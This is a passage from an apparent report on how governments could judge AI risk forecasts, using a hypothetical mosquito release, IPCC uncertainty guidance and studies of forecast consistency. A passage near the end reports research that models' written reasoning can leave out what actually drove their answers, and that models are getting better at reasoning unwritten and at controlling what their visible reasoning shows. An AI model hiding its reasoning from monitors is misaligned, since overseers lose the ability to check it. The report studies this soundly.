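Every key finding needs a traceable account in its chapter, describing the evidence, the agreement and the reasoning that led from them to the finding. The account lets readers dispute that reasoning, which matters most where authors had no formula to follow. For the 2007 report, authors had warming projections from several kinds of model and no standard way to combine them. They judged that warming by the 2090s was likely to be between 40% below and 60% above the main models' average, so an average of 3°C gave a range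 of 1.8–4.8°C. The range extends further above the average than below it because simulations suggested that changes in the carbon cycle would add to the warming.

Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they may stay too close to earlier estimates. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each author assess the uncertainty in writing before the group discusses it. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty.

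Their note encourages authors to describe the tails of a distribution, the unlikely outcomes at either end, because these can dominate the risk if the harm would be large, widespread, lasting or irreversible. If authors can't put a number on a tail, they should describe it in words. The 2007 report shows why this advice was needed. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022) recounts that the report left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its assessment but disclosed the omission. A city preparing for the top of the projected range of sea levels will build a very different levee from one preparing for the middle.

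The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science discussed such outcomes at greater length, calling them "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". For a scenario with very high emissions, it put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 0.63–1.01 metres. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. The figure was worth including despite the low confidence, since people planning a nuclear plant on the coast would want to know about it.

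The same report also covers the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The IPCC had earlier called a collapse this century "very unlikely" with high confidence, in a sentence that Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) used in a survey. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that the circulation would weaken, but had low confidence in how much. It had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and gave no probability for this. The newer statement was less precise, presumably because the IPCC trusted the models less on this point.

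IPCC authors can also be more confident that a risk is growing than about how large it is. R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) notes that the IPCC assessment reflected growing confidence that warming makes low-probability, high-impact events more likely.

### What review catches

One report can take three to four years to produce, according to IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the Panel has not endorsed. Each chapter has 10 to 20 authors, and governments and other organisations typically nominate five or six people for every place. The seventh assessment, now in progress, has 664 authors and review editors. A team of this kind is less likely than a single author to overlook a whole body of research.

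Outside experts review the first full draft, and experts and governments review the second. The sixth assessment's report on limiting climate change drew 22,000 comments in the expert round and 32,000 when governments joined. Authors must accept each comment or give a reason for rejecting it, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. Experts are well placed to catch factual mistakes and missing studies, and government reviewers can point out findings that officials would misunderstand. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to comment on the accuracy, balance, clarity and comprehensiveness of the first draft of its new physical science report, which they reviewed between August and October 2026.

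Each chapter also has two or three review editors, who check that the authors have considered the comments and advise on disputes. Without them, busy authors could dismiss an awkward objection with a one-sentence reply.

Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This can expose vague wording, but it also lets governments weaken findings they dislike. In O'Reilly's account of the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "unequivocally". The compromise applied it to the warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" rather than of the "climate system". Germany wanted stronger wording and asked why the authors called it "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. O'Reilly thinks some delegates used the rules on uncertainty language to slow the proceedings, but the authors had a real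 reason to give Germany, which was that natural variability can be high in the near term.

Despite this checking, the 2007 assessment gave 2035 instead of 2350 as a possible date for Himalayan glaciers to disappear, according to Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014). The IPCC's response to the 2010 outside review included guidance on the role of review editors and a proposed protocol for correcting errors in published reports.

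A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, and politics can make it longer. Governments have still not agreed on dates for the seventh assessment's three main reports. The options in October 2026 ranged from April 2028 to July 2029, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). In early December, governments approved a budget for 2027 but again put off the decision on dates, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

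### Do authors and readers understand the scales?

IPCC authors don't all use the guidance. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause and colleagues found that 81% of the physical scientists they surveyed followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% is rough. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) studied three special reports and interviewed their authors. Some treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others took confidence to be a judgement about the quality of a probability estimate.

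"Likely" should mean 66–100% at any confidence level, but the experts in the survey gave wider probability ranges when the term came with medium confidence than with high confidence. This is sensible, since weaker evidence often justifies a wider range. But if authors widen the range and readers widen it again because of the confidence label, the same uncertainty is counted twice.

Other readers have more trouble with these terms. Kause and colleagues cite research showing that people disagree about what "likely" means, and disagree more when the word appears in an IPCC sentence than when it stands alone. People also tend to interpret the terms to fit what they already believe. A health minister and a campaigner could read "very unlikely" in the same report on the mosquito release and infer different risks.

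It can also be hard to tell which claim a label applies to. Future Earth gives the example of a 2014 sentence that ended with "(medium confidence)". It said that the warming needed to trigger tipping points was uncertain, but that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature. The label might have covered the whole sentence or only its second half, and splitting the sentence would have removed the ambiguity.

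In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. For research on the effects of climate policies, they propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for studies and assess their quality by explicit rules. In medicine, reviewers already use a comparable system called GRADE to check a body of evidence for five weaknesses: bias in the studies, inconsistent or imprecise results, selective publication, and indirectness, meaning that the studies don't directly address the question at hand.

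O'Reilly objects that the system favours knowledge that fits its scales. If a key finding must have a calibrated label, research that is hard to label this way, including much interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge, is less likely to become a key finding.

Defenders reply that both scales are necessary. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told Future Earth that he sympathised with the IPCC's attempt to convey both probabilities and confidence in the underlying evidence. James Painter, who studied media coverage of climate risk, gave the example of a tipping point. Policymakers may ignore it if they hear only that its probability is low, but they might pay attention if they also hear that scientists are highly confident its impact would be major. The evidence on misreading seems to support writing clearer sentences and printing percentages next to the terms. Merging the scales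 would hide whether an estimate of 0.5% is well supported or a guess.

The IPCC does not appear to have revised the guidance for the seventh assessment. Its February 2026 briefing still cites the 2010 note, and the IPCC (2025) did not list uncertainty language among the 12 cross-cutting topics from the meeting that planned the reports. The February workshop aimed to consider how systematic reviews could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty, so the guidance may still change.

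### Rating the mosquito forecast

On the likelihood scale, the first AI forecaster's 0.5% is "exceptionally unlikely", while the other two forecasts, 1.5% and 5%, are "very unlikely". But using either term without a caveat would normally require high confidence, which the evidence is too limited to support. The forecasters had no earlier releases to study, so they had to rely on research about other species and other interventions. Reviewers using GRADE would mark this evidence down for indirectness. The three forecasts also differ by a factor of ten, and even if they agreed, agreement between AI systems would be a poor substitute for agreement among ecologists.

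The IPCC wrote its criteria for quantities such as temperature, but the governments could apply them to the risk itself, starting with criterion A. If nobody has defined "severe, lasting ecological harm", the quantity is ambiguous and doesn't qualify for a confidence level. Suppose the governments define it as the loss of a native species from an entire country for at least 50 years.

Ecologists could then ask about the direction of the effect (B). A release might threaten some species but also reduce insecticide spraying, which kills other insects. They might conclude, with medium confidence, that the release would raise the overall risk of losing a species.

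An order of magnitude (C) is harder to support. The three forecasts might show that the risk is nearer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, but only if reviewers have good reason to think that the systems didn't all miss the same danger. A range with a probability attached (D) would need evidence about the worst plausible case, which the forecasts don't provide. The governments would probably have to stop at B or C, with a statement such as "The release would raise the risk, perhaps to around 1%, on limited evidence", which is less impressive than "0.5%" but easier to defend.

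The governments could learn more by splitting the forecast into steps. Suppose the system multiplied a 5% chance that the genetic change would pass to another mosquito species by a 10% chance that severe harm would follow, giving an overall risk of 0.5%. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider rating a cause and its effect separately. Laboratory crosses might provide good evidence for the 5%, while the 10% might be little more than a guess. If the second figure were really 60%, the overall risk would be 3%. The governments could see from the separate ratings which step to study.

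A low confidence rating means that the evidence does little to rule out risks above or below 0.5%. How cautiously the governments should respond depends on their decision rule.

### Where the comparison with AI forecasts breaks down

The sixth assessment cited about 60,000 references, and its authors weighed them over several years. Alexander's forecast about colds cited 212 sources and took five minutes. The time matters more than the number of sources, because a published finding has usually faced objections from other scientists, while an AI forecast may be a single unpublished output that nobody has challenged.

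An AI system's written explanation may not be a traceable account, even if it looks like one. It may describe the evidence but leave out the statistical correction that turned 6.6% into 0.5%. The vendor might also replace the model before anyone can repeat the run. A traceable account would need the saved sources, the raw forecasts from every run, the correction and the model version.

Writing down judgements before discussion is easier to apply to AI forecasts. Alur and colleagues' agents already do something similar, though runs of one language model are less independent of each other than the members of a mixed team of ecologists. The ecologists would also need to record their own estimates before seeing the 0.5% figure, or they might anchor on it.

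The IPCC's briefing lists assigning confidence and likelihood ratings among the things AI "cannot do", and attributes these limits to how the systems work. It cites research in which general-purpose language models were overconfident and specialised ones struggled to capture the reasoning behind IPCC ratings. This research shows that those models did the task badly, but it doesn't establish that AI cannot do it. The IPCC can still have good reasons to keep the job for people. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) argues that the IPCC's choices about AI are social and political as well as technical. Under guidance for the coming special report on cities, authors are fully responsible for their text, must declare any use of AI, and should not use it to draw scientific conclusions.

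One advantage of AI forecasters is that their developers can test a confidence label quickly. A developer could have the system label each forecast "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, then check on settled questions whether the high-confidence forecasts changed less as new evidence arrived. A label that failed this test would be worthless even for ordinary questions, and one that passed would still be untested on questions like the mosquito release.

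## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Before any release, the governments can test the mosquito forecast with what researchers call a consistency check. They ask the AI forecaster related questions and see whether the answers contradict each other. If it gives severe harm a 0.5% chance, it should give a 99.5% chance that no severe harm will occur. If it answers 98%, the governments know immediately that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

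### Rules for related forecasts

Probability theory supplies the rules, including these four:

| Rule | What must hold | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5% for severe harm, 98% for no severe harm |
| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.8% for severe harm in one country, 0.5% for severe harm anywhere in the region |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 5% that the genetic change passes to another species, 10% that severe harm follows if it does, 2% for both |
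| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.5% for severe harm, when the answers to narrower questions imply 1.45% |

Suppose the forecaster gives a 5% chance that the genetic change will pass to another mosquito species, and puts the risk of severe harm at 10% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. Under the expected-evidence rule, its overall forecast should be the average of these two risks, weighted by the chance of each: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. If it gives 0.5% instead, it may have counted only the harm that follows a transfer (0.05 × 10%) and left out harm by any other route.

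### The trader's profit

Hardly any forecaster passes these checks perfectly, so researchers need to measure how badly each one fails. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this by treating each forecast as a price and calculating the profit a trader could make whatever the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. It should then be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

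At fixed prices the trader could repeat this without limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which prices move as the trader trades. Moving a price from p₀ to p earns ln(p/p₀) dollars if the ticket pays out and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. The trader does best by moving the two prices to about 45% and 55%, which guarantees a profit of about one cent. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

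V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This gives about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and 0.0001 for 50% and 51%. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure.

The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, but perhaps not strict enough for rare disasters. Forecasts of 0.5% for severe harm and 98% for no severe harm score 0.005. That is more than 20 times the score for forecasts of 50% and 51.5%, although both pairs miss a total of 100% by 1.5 percentage points. The first pair still passes, even though its forecasts imply different risks of severe harm, 0.5% and 2%.

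### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without written step-by-step reasoning. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions had settled in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. The ten checks were the four rules above, a rewording check and several rules for combined events. For each check, they built 500 sets of related questions, but they ran the expensive o1-preview on only 50.

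They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets, but the expected-evidence check was a very poor one. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the pattern. But the models' error rates on a standard knowledge test correlated somewhat less with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38) than the ten checks combined did. All these figures are rough because the study covered few forecasters.

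*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer models in September 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Each model answered 14 related questions about a share's return on the next trading day, such as whether it would fall within a certain range. The models ranked in nearly the same order for consistency as for accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.91). However, a model can be far more consistent than another and only slightly more accurate. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

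Because the check needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to returns on single days two, five and ten years away. The trader's profit against one model, GPT-OSS-120B, was 0.7–0.8 cents on these questions, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day. The long-range questions also had more complicated wording, so the longer time horizon may not explain the whole difference.

When this model saw all 14 next-day questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. An evaluator checking whether separate forecasts agree should therefore ask each question in a separate session, because a system that sees the questions together can adjust its answers to be consistent.

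Training a model to forecast seems to make it more consistent in most respects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tests a small model before and after such training, using Paleka and colleagues' published questions about events up to 2028. Violations of the rule for two events both happening fell by 75% on the trader's measure, but the model became less consistent on negation.

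### Forcing forecasts to agree

If accurate forecasters tend to be consistent, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, replacing its forecasts with the consistent prices the trader would set. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

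*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The larger win can't be more likely, and the smallest correction changes both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it wrong.

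The two corrected forecasts have a lower combined squared error whatever happens, but the guaranteed gain is tiny. If the candidate loses, for instance, the error falls from 0.41 to 0.405.

Yuan and colleagues tested several corrections to forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The model's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but they missed by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). Adjusting related forecasts as little as possible to make them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%, less than the 6.6% gained by averaging ten runs. When a language model with no special training for the task corrected the forecasts, they became consistent but 4% less accurate.

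Yuan and colleagues got their best result, a 9.3% improvement in the Brier score, by training a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. The improvement fell to 2.7% without the written reasoning. The 2024 result therefore still holds for simple corrections, but an inconsistency can lead to a better forecast if it prompts a person or a trained model to re-examine the evidence.

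### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every check and still be badly wrong. Suppose an AI forecaster gives these answers about the mosquito release:

- The chance that the genetic change passes to another species is 5%.
- If it does, the chance of severe harm is 6.2%.
- If it doesn't, the chance of severe harm is 0.2%.
- The overall chance of severe harm is 0.5%.

The last figure follows from the others (0.31% + 0.19% = 0.5%), and the forecaster's answers to every negated or combined question are consistent with them. But if the true chance of a transfer is 50%, the risk of severe harm is 3.2%, more than six times the forecast, and no consistency check can reveal the error.

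A set of forecasts must be consistent to be correct, but consistency is not enough. The consistency rules only require that all the answers could come from one probability distribution, which may have nothing to do with the real world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks.

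### Testing a single forecast

Other checks change how someone asks a question, or what evidence the system sees, and look for a change in the answer.

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question several times. If ten runs range from 0.1% to 4%, the governments shouldn't put much weight on a single answer of 0.5%. But in the shares test, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and its forecasts still contradicted each other.

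The variation between repeated runs also gives a baseline for other checks. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with a probability. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what variation between identical requests would explain. When exactly one of three labels could be correct and Jev was asked about each separately, its probabilities added up to 114% on average. Jev's developer had trained it to be calibrated, so a consistency check is still useful when a vendor has evidence of calibration.

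Rewording a question without changing its meaning shows whether the forecast depends on irrelevant details. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions. The remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the writer's phone battery was at 70% each made the forecasts significantly less consistent. Notes expressing optimism about the share, or a gut feeling that the probability was 70%, had the largest effects.

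A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. When asked for a percentage, the models reported confidence about 18 points higher, on average, for answers presented as their own. These were small or medium-sized models answering factual questions, so the effect may differ in AI forecasters. The governments could still submit the mosquito question in neutral, hopeful and worried versions. If the hopeful version gets 0.3% and the worried one 3%, and repeated runs of the same version vary much less, the wording is influencing the risk estimate.

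Removing a piece of evidence and running the forecast again shows how much the forecast depends on it. If one field study is decisive according to the explanation, but the forecast stays at 0.5% without it, the study may have had little influence. The forecast may also stay the same because the model learned the study's findings in training or because other sources repeat them.

Planting false evidence tests whether the system responds to new information and whether it checks what it reads. Suppose it has forecast a 10% risk if the genetic change passes to another species. A convincing fake report of such a transfer should move its forecast towards 10%. If the forecast doesn't move, the system may have ignored the report or correctly rejected it as a fake, and a reviewer would have to read the system's explanation to tell which.

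Tracing sources means opening each citation, confirming that it supports the claim, and following it back to the original data. This catches invented references and misread studies, and it can reveal that forty articles rely on one experiment. It can't show which sources the system missed. Tracing hundreds of citations by hand is slow, but language models can do some of the work. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used one to grade how forecasters chose sources, extracted evidence and reasoned from it to a prediction. On a sample of 170 predictions, the model's average grades were within half a point of human reviewers' on a scale with a maximum of 4.

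### Does written reasoning show what drove the forecast?

An explanation might be a sound argument for a forecast without describing how the system reached it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on a small model trained for forecasting. They removed articles from its prompt and compared the change in its forecast with the change in its written reasoning. In 23% of the removals that affected the forecast most, the reasoning stayed the same, so a reader would not have known from it that the article mattered.

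The model's explanations disclosed the influence of planted evidence more often, failing to disclose the influence of fabricated articles only 2.9% of the time. A reviewer who ran only this test would have judged the explanations too favourably.

Sarfati and colleagues also required a larger version of the model to answer before it wrote any reasoning. Its answer and confidence were usually close to those it gave after reasoning, and the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. The articles were already in the prompt, though, so the model could take them into account before writing anything. An AI forecaster that searches as it reasons can't base an early answer on evidence it hasn't yet found.

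The expected-evidence rule provides another test of reasoning. If a forecaster could predict that further thought would raise its forecast, it should raise the forecast now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared models' positions at the start and end of their reasoning, using another language model to judge both. Across many questions they fitted a line:

change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant

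A model's starting forecast should not predict how that forecast will change as the model reasons, so a regression of the change on the starting forecast should have a slope of zero. Tests generally found a positive slope, meaning that forecasts that started out leaning one way tended to move further that way. With a slope of 0.1, for example, forecasts that start at 80% rise by 6 points more, on average, than forecasts that start at 20%. Larger slopes went with worse Brier scores. Much of the reasoning seems to have reinforced a first impression, although the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are no longer current.

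Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

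One of these properties is that models need to write out the steps of a hard problem, and this need is shrinking. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. On a broader set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at probably 15–40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

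The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps as their basic training improves. Later training can also make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

This research is mostly about catching AI agents that misbehave, but it also matters for forecasts. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can presumably also choose and adjust a base rate that way. Its explanation may leave out the most important step, whether or not the model has a stake in the outcome.

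The governments can still judge the explanation as an argument. If it cites sound laboratory studies that support a 5% chance of transfer between species, those studies support the forecast however the system reached its number. Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that written reasoning contains information that can improve a forecast. But the explanation alone can't show that a minister's hopeful wording had no effect on the 0.5%. To check, the governments would have to change the wording and run the forecast again.

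## Forecasts that cannot be verified in time

Rewording the mosquito question or tracing its sources can expose errors, but only outcomes can show how often events given a 0.5% chance actually happen. Five obstacles keep the governments from getting that evidence before they decide.

### The outcome comes too late

Severe ecological harm might take decades to appear, so the governments would have to look for earlier signs. A sign is useful if it could change the forecast a lot. For example, the forecaster that estimated a 0.5% overall risk of severe harm gave a 5% chance that the genetic change passes to another species. It put the risk of severe harm at 6.2% if the change passes and 0.2% if it doesn't. A study that settled whether the change would pass would move the forecast to 6.2% or 0.2%. A study of how far the modified mosquitoes fly might only move it to 0.6% or 0.4%.

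In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find informative early questions about AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interview questions that would settle in 2030 were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This score measures how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should.

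People who disagree can look for such questions together. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to search for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. A worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The health minister and the campaigner against genetic engineering could do the same before a laboratory study begins, by writing down how much each possible result would change their views, which would make it harder for either of them to dismiss an unwelcome result.

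But the study would test only the 5%. The 6.2% applies after the change has passed to another wild species, so nobody can check it before then. Many of the most informative signs, such as a decline in other insects, would also appear only after the release. They could help a neighbouring country decide, but they would come too late for the governments that acted first.

A forecaster's short-term accuracy is a poor substitute for verifying their long-term forecasts. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions have since settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the settled questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about risks by 2100. Selecting the most accurate forecasters would therefore not have shown an institution whether to believe the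 high or the low risk estimates. Many of the settled questions were also too easy to be a good test of skill, because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation.

The tournament can't show whose long-term forecasts are right, so short-term skill may still matter for long-term accuracy. But in Merrill and colleagues' game worlds, the models that were best at short horizons were often worse at long ones, which is a reason not to assume that short-term skill carries over.

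### Only one branch happens

The 0.5% forecast can be scored only if the governments release the mosquitoes, and even then nobody will see what would have happened without the release. The governments also need to know whether the forecast is conditional or causal. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some action occurs, whereas a causal forecast gives the difference the action itself would make.

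Alexander illustrates the gap with a question someone might have asked in 2025 about whether a weak economy in 2027 is more likely if Democrats win the 2026 elections. A bad economy under a Republican president would help Democrats win and might last into 2027, so the correct answer could be yes even if a Democratic victory did the economy no harm.

The same gap could make the mosquito release look safer than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the genetic change can pass to another species, and that severe harm follows in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. A release without tests then carries a 2% risk of severe harm. Now suppose governments would normally run tests that detect the problem 75% of the time, and would cancel the release if they found it. The release goes ahead in 92.5% of cases and causes severe harm in 0.5% of all cases (10% × 25% × 20%). The risk given a release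 is therefore 0.5/92.5, or about 0.54%.

An AI forecaster asked how likely harm is "if the governments release the mosquitoes" could correctly answer 0.5% by assuming that the tests had gone well. If the governments skipped the tests because of this answer, they would face a 2% risk.

A forecaster can build a causal forecast out of conditional ones by considering each possible background separately:

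P(harm if we release) = sum over backgrounds of P(harm given release and background) × P

In the example, the backgrounds are "the change can pass" and "the change can't pass", and the sum is 20% × 0.1 + 0% × 0.9 = 2%. Ten yes-or-no background facts would require 1,024 combinations. Alexander notes that this is a crazy amount of work to ask of people but fairly little for an AI. The method fails if the list leaves out something that affects both the decision and the outcome. Alexander knew of at least one company trying something like it, but no studies of how well it works.

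AI forecasting companies already sell forecasts about both events outside the customer's control and choices the customer will make. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends conditional forecasts for the first and a separate tool for the second. A ministry that used the wrong tool would still get a plausible number, so it might not notice the mistake.

### Testing conditional and causal forecasts

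Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

To check a causal forecast, researchers need a world they can run more than once. The institute planned to use Freeciv because a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) presented small pilots as demonstrations. In these, researchers switched one civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 gold.

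Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) followed in November with a larger study under the same name, *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times, so they could count how often an event followed from a given position. They asked 24 language models for the probability of an event, revealed one true fact about the turns after the pause, and asked again. The correct second answer was the event's frequency among the continuations in which that fact held.

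When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were about as accurate as the first ones. No model beat a simple baseline that ignored the new fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games.

For causal forecasts, the researchers used a disease simulator instead of the game. The models read a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people. The researchers then told the models that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21 and asked how many new infections there would be by day 40 or day 60. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models generally did better.

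Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings and without research tools, so an AI forecaster with more reasoning and such tools could do better. The prompt also made the vaccine test easier by stating that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. A simulator contains only the causes its programmers put into it. It can show whether a forecaster reasons well about a known mechanism, but it can't test whether the forecaster would notice that the genetic change could cause harm in a way no ecologist has thought of.

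### Why honest advice requires a gamble

Scoring advice is also unreliable because nobody observes what the rejected option would have led to. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company will pick the option with the better forecast after hearing from the expert, then pay the expert for any improvement in the accuracy of that option's forecast.

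If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 of a point on a version of the Brier score. The company makes the worse investment and never learns that the expert lied about wind.

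Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a decision-maker simply follows an expert's forecasts, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the expert's single best policy. Chen and colleagues extended the result to markets with many experts. They found that, with some technical exceptions, honest reports are guaranteed only if every option has some chance of being taken, because an expert loses nothing by lying about an option that nobody will try.

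The decision-maker must also divide the score by the probability of the option it took. If it takes option a with probability R(a), the expert's expected score is

sum over options of R(a) × (score for a / R(a)) = sum over options of the score for a

The probabilities cancel out, so the expert has the same incentives as if the company had tried everything. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one exam question per student. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the ones less likely to be graded count for more.

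This remedy is unacceptable for the mosquito release. If the evidence pointed against the release, the governments would still have to carry it out with some probability, say 1 in 1,000, and multiply the forecaster's score by 1,000 if they did. A lower probability would require a larger multiplier. A company that picks the wrong kind of power station this way loses money, but the governments could not reverse the release.

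The threat would not be believable either. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out, forecasters must trust that no option has been ruled out, though they don't need to know the exact chances. A government that had just concluded that the release was dangerous would be very unlikely to go through with it because a lottery selected it.

Developers train language models with scores rather than payments, but the same problem could arise. If they scored a model only on the options that people chose after reading its forecasts, the scores would not reward accuracy about the options people rejected.

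Chen and colleagues suggest instead asking one expert for a recommendation and paying that expert a share of the result, such as a percentage of the energy company's profit. The company can then follow the advice every time. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies payments that also reward an honest forecast for the recommended option. Neither approach produces a dependable forecast for the option the expert advises against. Timing is also a problem for the mosquito release, because any lives saved would show up within a few years, but ecological harm might take longer. An expert paid based on the early results would have a reason to recommend the release.

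*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists proxy outcomes among the other known workarounds. The governments could ask for forecasts of twenty possible cage experiments, choose by lottery which ones to run, and score the forecaster on those. This would reward honest forecasts about the cage experiments, where a mistake is tolerable, but it would not show how well those forecasts carry over to the wild.

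### Forecasts that change what they predict

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, and most later work has kept it. This report uses "self-altering" for forecasts that do affect the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for them.

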